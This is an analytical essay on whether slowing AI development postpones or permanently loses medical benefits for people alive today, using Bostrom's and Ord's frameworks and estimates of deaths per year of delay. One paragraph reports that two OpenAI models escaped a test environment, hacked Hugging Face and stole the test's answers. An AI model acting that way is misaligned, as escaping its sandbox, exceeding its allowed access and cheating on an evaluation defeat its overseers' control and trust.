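# Does Slowing AI Delay Its Benefits or Lose Them? The Claims of People Alive Today

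## What is in dispute, and the ideas needed to follow it

Some people propose slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) to reduce the danger that very capable AI systems escape human control. One drawback is that terminally ill people may die before receiving treatments that AI could help develop. Josh Cason raised this objection on Twitter in 2023, during a wave of calls for a moratorium. He asked people to raise a hand if they or someone they loved had a terminal illness, believed that AI might greatly speed up medical work, and did not have "til Christmas" to wait through a "make believe moratorium".

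The journalist Kelsey Piper quoted Cason that year in an essay called *The Costs of Caution*, and took the objection seriously. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers. Piper reasoned that if AI could do everything they do, computers could run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of them, and someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years of such AI. Piper's grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best hope of living more than a few years longer. She still wanted AI to go slower because she thought the risk of an irrecoverable catastrophe was too high. She was assuming that researchers needed more time to make much progress on building such systems safely.

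One side holds that if AI is delayed, people will die waiting for treatments it would have brought sooner. In a 2023 manifesto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called such deaths a form of murder. The other side holds that moving too fast could kill everyone, including the people those treatments were meant to save. People with a personal stake argue on both sides. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* about the prospect of dying in an AI apocalypse before reaching 65. As Piper pointed out, both sides assume that AI will become able to do most of what human scientists do, and much more. Someone who expects only better chatbots has little reason to share either Cason's hope or Häggström's fear.

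### How slow is "slow"?

Slowing AI means any policy or choice that delays the arrival or use of more capable AI. This includes a temporary pause or one company's decision to hold back a finished model for two weeks.

Slowing AI is measured against the pace it would otherwise have taken, which may be very different from the pace people are used to. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, signed a July 2026 statement on "pacing" AI, and says that most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes Ball alongside a comparison from Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, that pausing is like braking a car and pacing is like not bolting a rocket engine to it. Pausing and pacing both count as slowing AI in the sense above. The philosopher Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for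 the sake of safety*, uses a related term, "capability restraint", for the *ability* to hold AI development back when safety requires it. A society could have that ability and never use it, so having it would not by itself delay AI's benefits.

Proposals to slow AI range from delays of months to delays of decades. Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model is allowed to help improve its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a rule would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty. Lifland's own organization, the nonprofit AI Futures Project, has a plan that would delay superintelligence until 2040,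 as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contemplates a delay of decades. The people who signed an open letter in October 2025 wanted a ban until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, and named no date, according to Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*. Far more people will die during a delay of decades than during one of a few months, so anyone who objects to slowing AI on behalf of the dying has to specify the length of the delay.

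### Superintelligence and catastrophe risk

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including medical research. Some sources use the word differently. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reserves the word for AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That may suit a treaty, but it makes danger part of the definition, and how dangerous superintelligence would be is part of the dispute. The US government added to the confusion in September 2026 with an executive order that renamed AI itself "Super Intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The new name implies nothing about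 what the systems can do.

Catastrophe risk is the probability that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Soares describes experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who see a chance of 90% or more.

Many published estimates also include outcomes in which not everyone dies. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts about 40% on an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction or worse, and another 30% on a future that has some good in it but falls radically short of what a wiser civilisation could have had. He calls these figures very approximate and says they change from day to day. The two outcomes are very different for a patient alive now, because the second might still include a cure for her disease.

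### Postponed, forfeited, foreclosed

When AI slows down, or goes wrong, a benefit can meet one of three fates.

- **Postponed:** it arrives later but still reaches the person. A woman with arthritis gets her cure at 45 instead of 40.
- **Forfeited:** a particular person never receives it, because they die before it arrives. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, as Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
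- **Foreclosed:** nobody will ever receive it, because a catastrophe or a permanent ban has removed the chance. AI kills everyone in 2035, and no one ever cures Alzheimer's disease.

The death of Amodei's father is an example of a forfeited benefit, though it had nothing to do with slowing AI. Such losses are ordinary, because every medical advance comes too late for some people.

Foreclosure worries people on both sides: those who favour caution fear catastrophe, while those who favour speed often fear a pause that never ends. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that a pause now would probably mean never developing it. Wolajacy reasons that investment drives AI's present speed, that investors are easily frightened, and that lost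 momentum will be hard to regain. This is a forecast about investors, and wolajacy allows that the steady improvement of computer chips would outlast an investment slump, so this mechanism alone could lead to a very long postponement rather than a permanent loss. Some supporters of pacing share the worry. An OpenAI employee who writes as viemccoy signed the July statement while promising to fight against pausing forever, siding with those who want to eliminate death and disease.

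A benefit counts as having arrived when it reaches people, which may be years after a laboratory result. The delivery lag is the time between a discovery and its use by most of the people who need it. Delay affects wealth a little differently from cures. An economy that begins an AI boom five years late may later grow as fast as it would have without the delay, but still be poorer in every year. This lasting gap in income is a level loss.

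### Measuring a loss, and whose losses count

How much a person could lose by waiting depends first on how likely they are to die during the wait. The yearly probability of dying is called the mortality hazard. If it stays constant at *m*, remaining life expectancy is 1/*m* years, so a hazard of 2.5% a year gives 1/0.025, or 40 years. Among a thousand people with that hazard, 25 would die in the first year and about 24 of the remaining 975 in the second. Many would die early, but a few would live more than a hundred more years, which brings the average to 40.

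The real hazard of death rises steeply with age. A constant hazard implies that someone who has already survived ten years can still expect to live another forty. This is tolerable as a rough description of a whole population but badly wrong for a woman of 85.

A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is a year of life weighted by how good it is. A year in full health counts as 1, and ten years with an illness weighted at 0.6 count as 6. The unit matters in this debate because people hope AI will make life better as well as longer, and counting years alone would leave out improvements in quality.

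A discount rate sets how much less a benefit counts for each year it is delayed. At 3% a year, a QALY 24 years from now counts for a little under half of a QALY today. The rate is meant to capture only impatience. The chance of dying before the benefit arrives is already in the mortality hazard, so including it in the discount rate would count it twice.

Risk aversion describes how fast the value of extra consumption, or of extra years of life, falls as a person has more of them. A strongly risk-averse person might refuse to risk forty fairly secure years for a 50% chance of a thousand, even though the gamble offers far more years on average.

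This leaves open whose years to count. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. In this debate, those people are usually everyone alive now.

On the impersonal view, the welfare of people who might exist later also counts, even if their existence depends on what people choose today. This view and the person-affecting view can give different answers about the same delay, so it helps to know which one a writer has adopted. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) calculates launch dates on the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work.

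### Why the question is practical in late 2026

When Piper wrote, the leading AI companies were not proposing to slow down. Amodei says that a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that calls for a slowdown used to come from AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres, but by July 2026 were coming increasingly from co-founders and chief scientists.

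An accident at OpenAI had helped to change minds. The company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes widespread alarm inside and outside the laboratories. After this, employees of rival companies, eventually 1,386 of them, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement that Ball and viemccoy signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wanted these tools because AI may soon automate AI research, and progress could then become too fast for humans to understand and control.

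In September Amodei went further and called for a slower pace of improvement now. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. In the same essay he says that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His position is close to Piper's, but Amodei could act on it. He thinks that even an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

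Not everyone trusts Anthropic on this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, but also that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry police itself. At the end of September the White House and the companies signed a voluntary accord, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

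As of early December 2026, the disagreement has shifted to how much to slow AI and how soon. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants legislation that includes speed limits and has committed Anthropic to a 14-day waiting period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that a wait of that length, if kept up throughout AI's acceleration, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try for an international deal, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years.

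## How the same delay postpones a benefit for humanity and loses it for a person

Suppose a new treatment arrives at date T and people use it until humanity ends at a much later date E. If a delay of d years doesn't change E, humanity has the treatment for d fewer years and loses the fraction d/(E − T) of the benefit. A five-year delay reduces the benefit by 0.5% over a thousand years of use and by 0.0005% over a million years.

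The effect of a delay on one person depends on when she would die without the treatment. If she would die before T, the date the treatment would arrive without the delay, she misses it either way. If she would live past T + d, the delayed date, she still gets the treatment, but later. If she would die between the two dates, the delay makes her lose the whole benefit. A longer delay puts more people in this last group, but it doesn't increase how much each of them loses.

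### Three people and a five-year delay

Suppose three people are aged 85, 50 and 10, and a treatment due in ten years would add 20 healthy years to the life of anyone who takes it. A five-year delay would move it to year 15, when they would be 100, 65 and 25. The chances of death in the table are made up but roughly realistic for a rich country.

| Age today | Dies before year 10 (misses it either way) | Dies between years 10 and 15 (forfeits it) | Alive in year 15 (gets it late) | Average loss from the delay |
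|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 80% | 16% | 4% | 3.2 years |
| 50 | 6% | 4% | 90% | about 10 months |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 99.5% | about 3 weeks |

The 85-year-old's loss of 3.2 years is an average. She would lose either 20 years or nothing, and most likely nothing, because she would probably have died before year 10 anyway. So the oldest people do not always have the most to lose. A 75-year-old is much more likely to reach year 10 and could still easily die in the five years after it, so her expected loss from this delay is probably larger than the 85-year-old's. If the treatment were due next year, the 85-year-old would have more to lose than the 75-year-old.

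The delay may not harm the child at all. If the treatment is for a disease of old age, she doesn't need it at 20 and loses nothing by getting it at 25. But a 50-year-old who is already in pain suffers longer because of the delay, even if he lives to be treated.

It would be a mistake to think of humanity's 0.5% as a separate, smaller loss. It consists of what these people and others like them lose. If the treatment would have saved a million people a year for a thousand years, a five-year delay costs five million lives out of a billion. Someone who calls that half a percent and someone who calls it five million deaths are describing the same event. (How many deaths one can really attribute to a year of slower AI is a separate calculation.)

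The percentage becomes useful when the delay also changes the chance that humanity survives. If people would use the treatment for L years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds about L/100 years of expected use. Someone who simply adds up benefits over time would therefore accept a delay of up to roughly L/100 years to get that reduction, which is ten years if L is a thousand and ten million years if L is a billion.

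### Bostrom's argument about space settlement

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, makes this calculation for the settlement of space, a far larger benefit than a medical treatment. Stars are burning now, and nobody is using their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support worthwhile lives, so each year of delay in settlement loses a year of such lives.

Bostrom estimates the loss using round numbers. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. With technology that others had already sketched in some detail, each star could power about 10^42 computer operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the supercluster could support about 10^38 simulated human minds at once, or about 10^38 lives per century. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay loses some 3 × 10^28 potential lives, which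 he rounds to 10^29. For readers who doubt that a computer could run a human mind, he also estimates the loss for biological humans, which at ten billion per star is still more than 10^13 lives a second.

Bostrom rejects the conclusion that we should develop technology as fast as possible, though he acknowledges that this argument appears to support it. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. A total utilitarian, who takes the impersonal view and wants the largest possible sum of well-being, should therefore care far more about whether settlement happens than about when. Existential risk is the risk of extinction, or of another disaster that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. Bostrom calculates that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10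 million years.

The 10^29 does not affect that last comparison, because the number of lives per second multiplies the loss from delay and the loss from extinction alike, and so cancels out. A reader who thinks simulated minds are nonsense should get the same 10 million years. The figure depends on how long the future could last, and on whether lives that never begin count as losses, which many philosophers deny. One does not have to be a utilitarian to accept it. Bostrom thinks a similar conclusion follows on any view that adds up what is good in different lives and does not discount it heavily for coming later. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, even calls a delay of several million years "brief" in this context.

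The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, writers typically use it to mean what is lost if settlement fails, whereas Bostrom's subtitle refers to delay. Citing "astronomical waste" against slowing AI can mislead, because Bostrom's paper recommends that total utilitarians put safety before speed.

### What the same paper says about people already alive

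The conclusion changes in the paper's fourth section, where Bostrom turns to the person-affecting view. On that view, extinction is bad because it cuts actual lives short, and leaving the galaxies empty harms no one.

He works through two cases. In one, nobody alive today will live long enough to benefit much from the resources in space. Extinction would then take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. That is a terrible loss, but he puts it in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. He thinks reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not dominate every other concern.

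In the other case, some people alive today live to see it because medicine learns to halt and reverse ageing in time. Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1%, given how badly technological forecasts have done in the past. Even a 1% chance matters enormously if very long lives in vastly better conditions are worth as much as he suspects they might be. He is unsure how much such lives are worth. He remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of more modest means, so more resources may add little. But advanced technology might offer new ways of turning resources into a good life.

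With a stake that large, existing people have a strong reason to avoid extinction. They also have a strong reason to hurry, because they benefit only if they are still alive when the benefits arrive. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The 10-million-year figure doesn't apply here, because a delay of even 150 years would leave none of today's people alive, however safe it made the future.

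The 2003 paper contains the core arguments of both sides of the present dispute. This is why Bostrom can write in 2026 that quite high risks from superintelligence may be worth taking for the sake of people now living, without retracting what he wrote in 2003. In a footnote to the 2026 paper, he describes the earlier one as showing that very long delays can "theoretically be impersonally optimal" if they lower existential risk.

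In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) split the goal into two parts. Life originating on Earth should *eventually* reach its full potential, and this should preferably happen *soon enough* for existing people to enjoy some of it. They write that the weight given to each part depends on one's values. In a footnote, they add that concern for oneself does not always favour speed. A person who cares little about the distant part of her own life might want superintelligence postponed until she is close to death, because its arrival could bring a burst of danger and by then she would have little left to lose.

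### Ord's classification of changes to humanity's path

The long-run future can change in ways other than extinction and delay. Beckstead (2013) argues in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* that Bostrom's reasoning supports improving humanity's long-term potential in general and gives no special place to preventing existential catastrophes. Ord offers a way to compare the options in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.

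Ord draws a curve showing how much value there is in the world at each moment from now until humanity ends. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. People who disagree about what is valuable can each draw their own curve, as long as they think value comes in amounts that can be added up across time. Ord counts later value as much as earlier value. He describes four idealised ways of changing the curve and compares them with improving humanity's chance of surviving a danger in the near future.

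| Change | What happens to the curve | What it is worth if the end date stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Shifts earlier by some number of years | Years gained × (final value per year − present value per year) |
| Speed-up | Everything happens faster by some percentage, for good | A share of the whole duration × (final value per year − average value per year) |
| Gain | Rises by a fixed amount | Amount × duration |
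| Enhancement | Rises by a fixed percentage | Percentage × total value of the future |
| Better odds of survival | The same curve, with a higher chance of happening | Percentage increase in the odds × total value of the future |

A temporary pause in AI is a negative advancement. Ord assumes that humanity stays at its present level during the delay and then follows its original path. Suppose the world produces 1 unit of value a year now and will produce 100 a year at the end of humanity's existence. A five-year delay adds five years at 1 and removes the last five at 100, for a net loss of 495. The loss is the same whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or ten million, because it depends only on the length of the delay and the yearly value now and at the end.

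Improving the odds of survival, by contrast, multiplies the expected value of the whole future. In Ord's example, cutting a near-term risk to humanity from 20% to 19% raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81%, which makes the expected value of the future 1.25% higher, however large that future is. For a species that would otherwise last a million years, most of them at a high plateau of value, he finds that bringing progress forward by a year is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of survival. He thinks the improvement in the odds would be much easier to achieve. Ord's result agrees with Bostrom's but doesn't depend on estimating the number of simulated minds.

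Unlike the loss from a pause, the loss from a permanent slowdown would grow with the length of the future. If AI progress ran 1% slower forever, humanity would fall further behind its old path every century. But Ord doubts that many changes of speed are permanent. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever started it first probably only made it happen sooner. He says the same of scientific discoveries, which someone else would usually have made later. If that holds for cures, an AI that designs one mostly changes when humanity as a whole gets it.

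Ord's curve shows how much value exists in each year but not who has it. The missing 495 units combine the loss of the 85-year-old who dies in year 12 with the losses of everyone who only had to wait. Separating out her loss requires people's dates of birth and death.

### When the end date moves too

Everything so far assumes that humanity ends on a fixed date, regardless of what anyone does about progress. Ord thinks this may be wrong and explains why in a shorter essay, *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024).

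An outside event, such as an asteroid or the death of the sun, could end humanity. If one will, then advancing all progress by a year replaces a year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, presumably much better, quality. That benefit is lasting and does not depend on impatience.

Other endings result from human actions, such as nuclear war, exhausting resources, or inventing a technology that destroys humanity. In these cases, advancing all progress by a year also brings the ending forward by a year. People reach each later stage sooner but lose the year they skipped. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer. In his formula, the value of an advancement drops to minus the value of one year at the present level, which is a loss as long as life today is worth living.

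Suppose a certain kind of AI would kill everyone soon after its creation, whatever the date. If it were delayed by five years, no one would lose a cure that depended on surviving it, and everyone would gain up to five more years of life. The delay would therefore be a small gain for both the 85-year-old and humanity.

Ord does not say which kind of ending is likelier, and he insists that he is not arguing against progress. He objects that advocates of progress rarely ask which is likelier. Economic models tend to obscure the question because they assume progress continues forever, so there is always more future to bring forward. He also describes a middle case that favours speed. If humanity faces some danger every year regardless of progress, arriving a year earlier might avoid a year of that danger. He doubts this would matter much for natural dangers, which are small, and thinks progress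 seems to be adding larger ones.

The simple version of a moving end date also leaves out what matters most to people who want to slow AI. They hope to learn something during the delay that changes the path, rather than follow the same path to the same fate five years later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a benchmark for separating the effect of delay from the effect of learning. In it, a laboratory pauses and then resumes the same path, at the same pace and with the same share of effort going to safety. The pause is worthwhile if the research done during it removes more danger from the remaining steps than the laboratory incurs in the meantime from its existing systems, which may also be dangerous. The benchmark no longer applies if computing power keeps growing during the pause, because the laboratory then has more of it when it resumes.

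### A delay can end, and an extinction cannot

People who wait five years can use what they have learned to decide again whether to launch, wait longer, or give up on the project. If they launch and everyone dies, nobody can revisit the decision. This is a reason for humanity to lean towards waiting even when launching and waiting look about equally good. Bostrom argues more generally in the 2013 paper that we may be badly confused about what a good future would look like, so keeping the ability to find out and change course is very valuable.

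An option to decide later is valuable only if people will know more later and can act on it, and during the wait the world is still exposed to pandemics, wars and the AI it already has. Some people will also die before humanity uses the option. If the 85-year-old dies in year 12, nobody can reopen the decision for her in year 15. Her death is as final for her as extinction would be. Either choice may do something irreversible to her or to the 10-year-old, so irreversibility cannot settle the matter between them.

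A delay that never ends loses the benefit for humanity too. Bostrom lists "permanent stagnation" beside extinction as a kind of existential catastrophe. It includes "plateauing", in which progress levels off far below what technology could achieve, for instance because a stable world government blocks further change. In the terms used above, d is then so large that T + d falls after E.

On an impersonal view, the risk that a pause becomes permanent counts against pausing in much the same way as the risk of extinction counts against launching. If the world could one day produce 100 units of value a year but stays at 1 forever, it loses 99% of what it might have had, which is nearly as bad as losing everything. So a pause that cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points but had a 3% chance of never ending would probably be worse than not pausing.

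Extinction and a permanent pause differ much more for people now alive. Extinction would take away the years they already expect to have, while a pause would take away only the additional life and health that AI might have brought. Under a permanent pause, a 10-year-old would still have about 70 years to live. How much worse extinction is for her depends on how she values those 70 years against a chance of many more.

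A ban is also hard to sustain forever. Bostrom notes that stagnation is more likely to end the longer the period considered, either in further progress or in collapse. If a ban lasted two centuries and then gave way to safe superintelligence, humanity would have lost very little by Ord's measure, but everyone alive when the ban began would have died without the benefit.

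## Counting the deaths attributed to each year of slower AI

About 63 million people die each year, and the best-known figures for deaths attributed to slower AI scale that total to a length of time. Piper cites 150,000 deaths a day to show how much work is left for medicine, and says that nearly all of them are "in some sense" preventable with advanced enough technology. Bostrom cites 170,000 a day in describing how the world would go on without superintelligence. Neither presents the figure as the number of deaths a day's delay would cause.

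Others do estimate the number of deaths. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos says that AI "will make us immortal" and that each month of delay therefore means 5 million deaths. Peter Clarke quotes him approvingly in Merion West but concedes that not all of these people die of age-related illness. Matthew Barnett, who argues for accelerating AI, writes that during a decade of delay "nearly a billion" people would die whom faster progress might have saved.

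### Do the totals add up?

Over a year, Piper's figure comes to 55 million deaths, Bostrom's to 62 million and Domingos's to 60 million. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million for 2025. Statistics Times (2025) gives 172,975 deaths a day. *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED, lists a population of 8.3 billion and a death rate of 7.7 per thousand, or about 64 million deaths a year.

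These three sources agree because they all use United Nations data. The UN's latest revision dates from 2024, and the next is expected in July 2027, according to Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2026), so the figures for 2025 and 2026 are projections. The Global Burden of Disease study separately estimates about 60 million deaths a year. So Piper's figure is a little low, and Bostrom's and Domingos's are about right as counts of all deaths.

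Barnett's figure is too high for the coming decade. At the present rate of 63 million deaths a year, 630 million people would die in ten years. In an online exchange, Barnett made a more careful estimate of 680 million by assuming that annual deaths would rise to about 74 million in 2035. Not all of those people are alive now. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2025, according to a Bill Gates letter quoted in Fortune (2026), so very roughly 40 million of the 680 million would be children born after the delay began.

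Deaths over a decade come close to a billion only if nearly 100 million people die each year. The UN expects annual deaths to reach that level as the world's population ages, but not for decades, and projects 123 million in 2100. The "nearly a billion" would be about right if the cures spread late in the century and saved everyone. That timing is hard to reconcile with the hope that AI will transform medicine soon.

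Another error is to assume a constant mortality hazard, which exaggerates how many people die during a delay of a few years. Bostrom's simple model gives everyone a hazard of 1/40 a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths among 8.3 billion people in the first year, over three times the real number. That rate implies an average of 40 remaining years, which is about right, but much of the world is young and most of those deaths will come later.

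Even an accurate total of deaths is a poor measure of the harm done by delay. Using it that way assumes that AI would save everyone who would otherwise die, in every country, from the day it arrives, and that nothing else would have saved any of them. The total includes people who die in car crashes and children who die of diseases that existing vaccines prevent.

### A better estimate, step by step

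A more careful estimate starts with the total and multiplies it by five fractions.

**The share of deaths due to ageing and disease.** The World Health Organization's latest estimates, summarised in *Public health round-up*, attribute 74% of deaths in 2023 to noncommunicable diseases such as heart disease and cancer, up from 58% in 2000. This figure only roughly measures deaths from ageing, because it includes a 30-year-old who dies of leukaemia and excludes an 88-year-old who dies of pneumonia. Kuruc and Manley argue in *The ethics, economics, and demographics of delaying aging* that ageing causes most deaths even in the least developed regions. Old age is by far the greatest risk factor for nearly all heart disease, cancer and dementia, and a major one for death from infections and accidents. The low case below counts only the 74%. The middle case adds deaths from some infections that kill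 people mainly because they are old, and the high case includes deaths from almost every illness.

Nobody has data on the share of those deaths that AI-derived treatments would prevent. The treatments might cure a few cancers or reverse ageing altogether. In Bostrom's model, success gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 1 in 1,400 a year. At today's population, about 6 million people a year would still die, which falls short of the immortality Domingos expects. The high case uses the model's reduction, which would prevent about 90% of present deaths.

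The number of lives a treatment saves depends on the share of people it reaches. Deaths among young children rose from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, the first increase this century. Gates blames cuts in aid from rich countries. If he is right, children died because fewer of them received help that already existed, and a new discovery would not by itself have saved them.

The number of deaths attributed to each year of slower AI depends on how likely AI is to deliver cures. AI may prove less useful in medicine than people hope, or go badly wrong before it cures anything.

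A count of deaths caused by slower AI should include only those that ordinary medicine would not have prevented anyway. Global life expectancy at birth has risen from 46 years in 1950 to 74 today, according to UN figures reported by Inter Press Service. Remaining life expectancy at 65 has risen more slowly, from 11 years to 18 over the same period, or about one year per decade. Ordinary medicine would probably keep making gains like these during a delay.

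| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 63 million | 63 million | 63 million |
| Due to ageing or disease | 74% | 80% | 90% |
| Preventable with AI-derived treatments | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Reached by those treatments | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Probability that AI delivers them | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Not prevented by other medicine | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| **Expected deaths prevented a year** | **450,000** | **7 million** | **41 million** |

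These cases are illustrations, and most of the percentages are guesses. A reader who disagrees with one can replace it and multiply again. The middle result of 7 million is an average of two outcomes assumed to be equally likely, saving 14 million people a year and saving none. Someone certain of the first outcome would use 14 million instead.

The high result is about 90 times the low one. Both are less plausible than any single guess behind them, because each requires all five optimistic or all five pessimistic guesses to be right. The middle column is perhaps more instructive, because its fractions are all at least a half but their product is only 11% of all deaths. The estimate would be 63 million only if every fraction were 100%.

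### Why a delay of *d* years costs *d* times *A*

Let *A* be the number of deaths the treatments prevent each year once their use has stopped spreading. Clinical trials, manufacturing and much else slow that spread, so the treatments would save few people in their first years. Even so, the total number of deaths from a short delay is not small.

Suppose that in the middle case the treatments take 20 years to reach their full effect, in equal steps. They save 350,000 people in the first year, 700,000 in the second, and so on up to 7 million in the twentieth year and every year after it. A one-year delay means they save 350,000 fewer people in each of those 20 years and the same number in every later year. Over the 20 years, that adds up to 7 million more deaths.

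If the treatments took 40 years to spread, the delay would cause 175,000 deaths a year for 40 years, again 7 million in total. If they spread overnight, all 7 million deaths would occur in the first year.

In general, let *P(t)* be the number of deaths the treatments prevent *t* years after they first become available. Add up the deaths prevented until some distant year *H*, counted from the date the treatments would have arrived without a delay. A delay of *d* years leaves only *H − d* years in which to save people, so the loss is

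∫₀ᴴ *P(t)* d*t* − ∫₀ᴴ⁻ᵈ *P(t)* d*t* = ∫ from *H − d* to *H* of *P(t)* d*t* = *d* × *A*

as long as *P* has levelled off at *A* by the year *H − d*. The slow early years cancel out because the world goes through them either way. What it loses is *d* years at full effect.

This result holds only if the delay leaves the rest of the curve unchanged. If hospitals and drug factories used the extra time to prepare, the treatments might spread faster once they arrived, and the loss would be smaller than *d* × *A*. If annual deaths grow as the UN expects before the treatments spread, *A* should be a share of that larger number instead of today's 63 million.

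The value of *d* is also easy to get wrong. It is the delay in the *treatments*, and a one-year pause in training new AI models might delay those by more or less than a year. Lifland estimates that the waits Amodei suggests would delay white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. If medical treatments were delayed by the same amount, the middle case would give 2 to 3 million deaths, and Domingos's rate would give 17 to 25 million.

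### A slow rise changes who dies

If the first treatments were to arrive in five years and take 20 years to spread, a one-year delay would cause no additional deaths during the first five years. The additional deaths would occur from about the sixth year to the twenty-fifth. Most people who die of age-related disease in that period are now in their fifties, sixties and seventies, and many are healthy.

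Under these assumptions, the delay hardly affects the terminally ill people Josh Cason spoke for, because they would die before the treatments arrived on either schedule. A faster rise would bring the losses forward, and if treatments were months away and could spread at once, these patients would be the ones who lost from the delay. The argument on their behalf depends on that speed, but the total of *d* × *A* does not.

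Kuruc and Manley think it shouldn't matter to a patient and impartial altruist whether the people who die "right on the cusp of new treatments" for ageing are us, our grandchildren or a more distant generation. On that view, 7 million deaths spread over 40 years are as bad as 7 million next year. Someone who cares only about people now alive would mostly agree at first, because nearly everyone who will die of old age in the next few decades has already been born. But the longer the rise takes, the more of the loss falls on people who don't yet exist.

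### When other research would find the same cures

The last fraction in the table represents the contribution of ordinary medicine as a fixed share, but that contribution depends on when other researchers would find each cure compared with when AI would.

Suppose three diseases each cause 10 million deaths a year that a cure would prevent. AI would cure all three in 2036. Without AI, other research would cure one in 2034, another in 2039 and the last in 2090. For simplicity, assume each cure reaches everyone who needs it immediately.

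- Delaying AI by one year costs nothing for the disease that other researchers have already cured, and 10 million lives for each of the other two. The total is 20 million, instead of the 30 million that one gets by ignoring other research.
- Delaying AI by five years still costs nothing for the disease cured in 2034. It costs 30 million lives for the disease that other researchers cure in 2039 and 50 million for the one that would otherwise wait until 2090. The total is 80 million instead of 150 million.

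Other research limits how many deaths from each disease can be attributed to slower AI. Once ordinary research finds a cure, further delay to AI adds no more deaths from that disease. This limit matters most for long delays and for cures that were already close. It does little to reduce the deaths attributed to a one-year delay if ordinary research is still 50 years from a cure. The limit is also higher if the slowdown takes useful AI tools away from other researchers, since their cures would then come later too.

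It is very hard to say how close ordinary research is to treating ageing itself. Kuruc and Manley report that the US National Institutes of Health gave only $390 million of its $45 billion budget in 2022 to its division for the biology of ageing. They also cite a survey in which fewer than half of experts in the field moderately or strongly agreed that scientists understand the basic mechanisms relatively well. The slow gains among older people since 1950 may therefore partly reflect low spending on ageing research, which would make them a weak guide to how long a well-funded effort would take.

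Kuruc and Manley expect treatments to come eventually, so they describe the benefit of research as bringing a discovery forward. They add that research is worth still more if the discovery would never come without it. Likewise, if superintelligence is the only way to reverse ageing, there is no ceiling, and every year of delay loses the full *A*.

### What a "prevented" death is worth

Everyone dies eventually, so preventing a death means postponing it. Kuruc and Manley study a hypothetical treatment that delays age-related decline by 20 years. If everybody received it at once, deaths from ageing would almost stop for 20 years and then return to roughly their old rate, as people reached the end of their longer lives.

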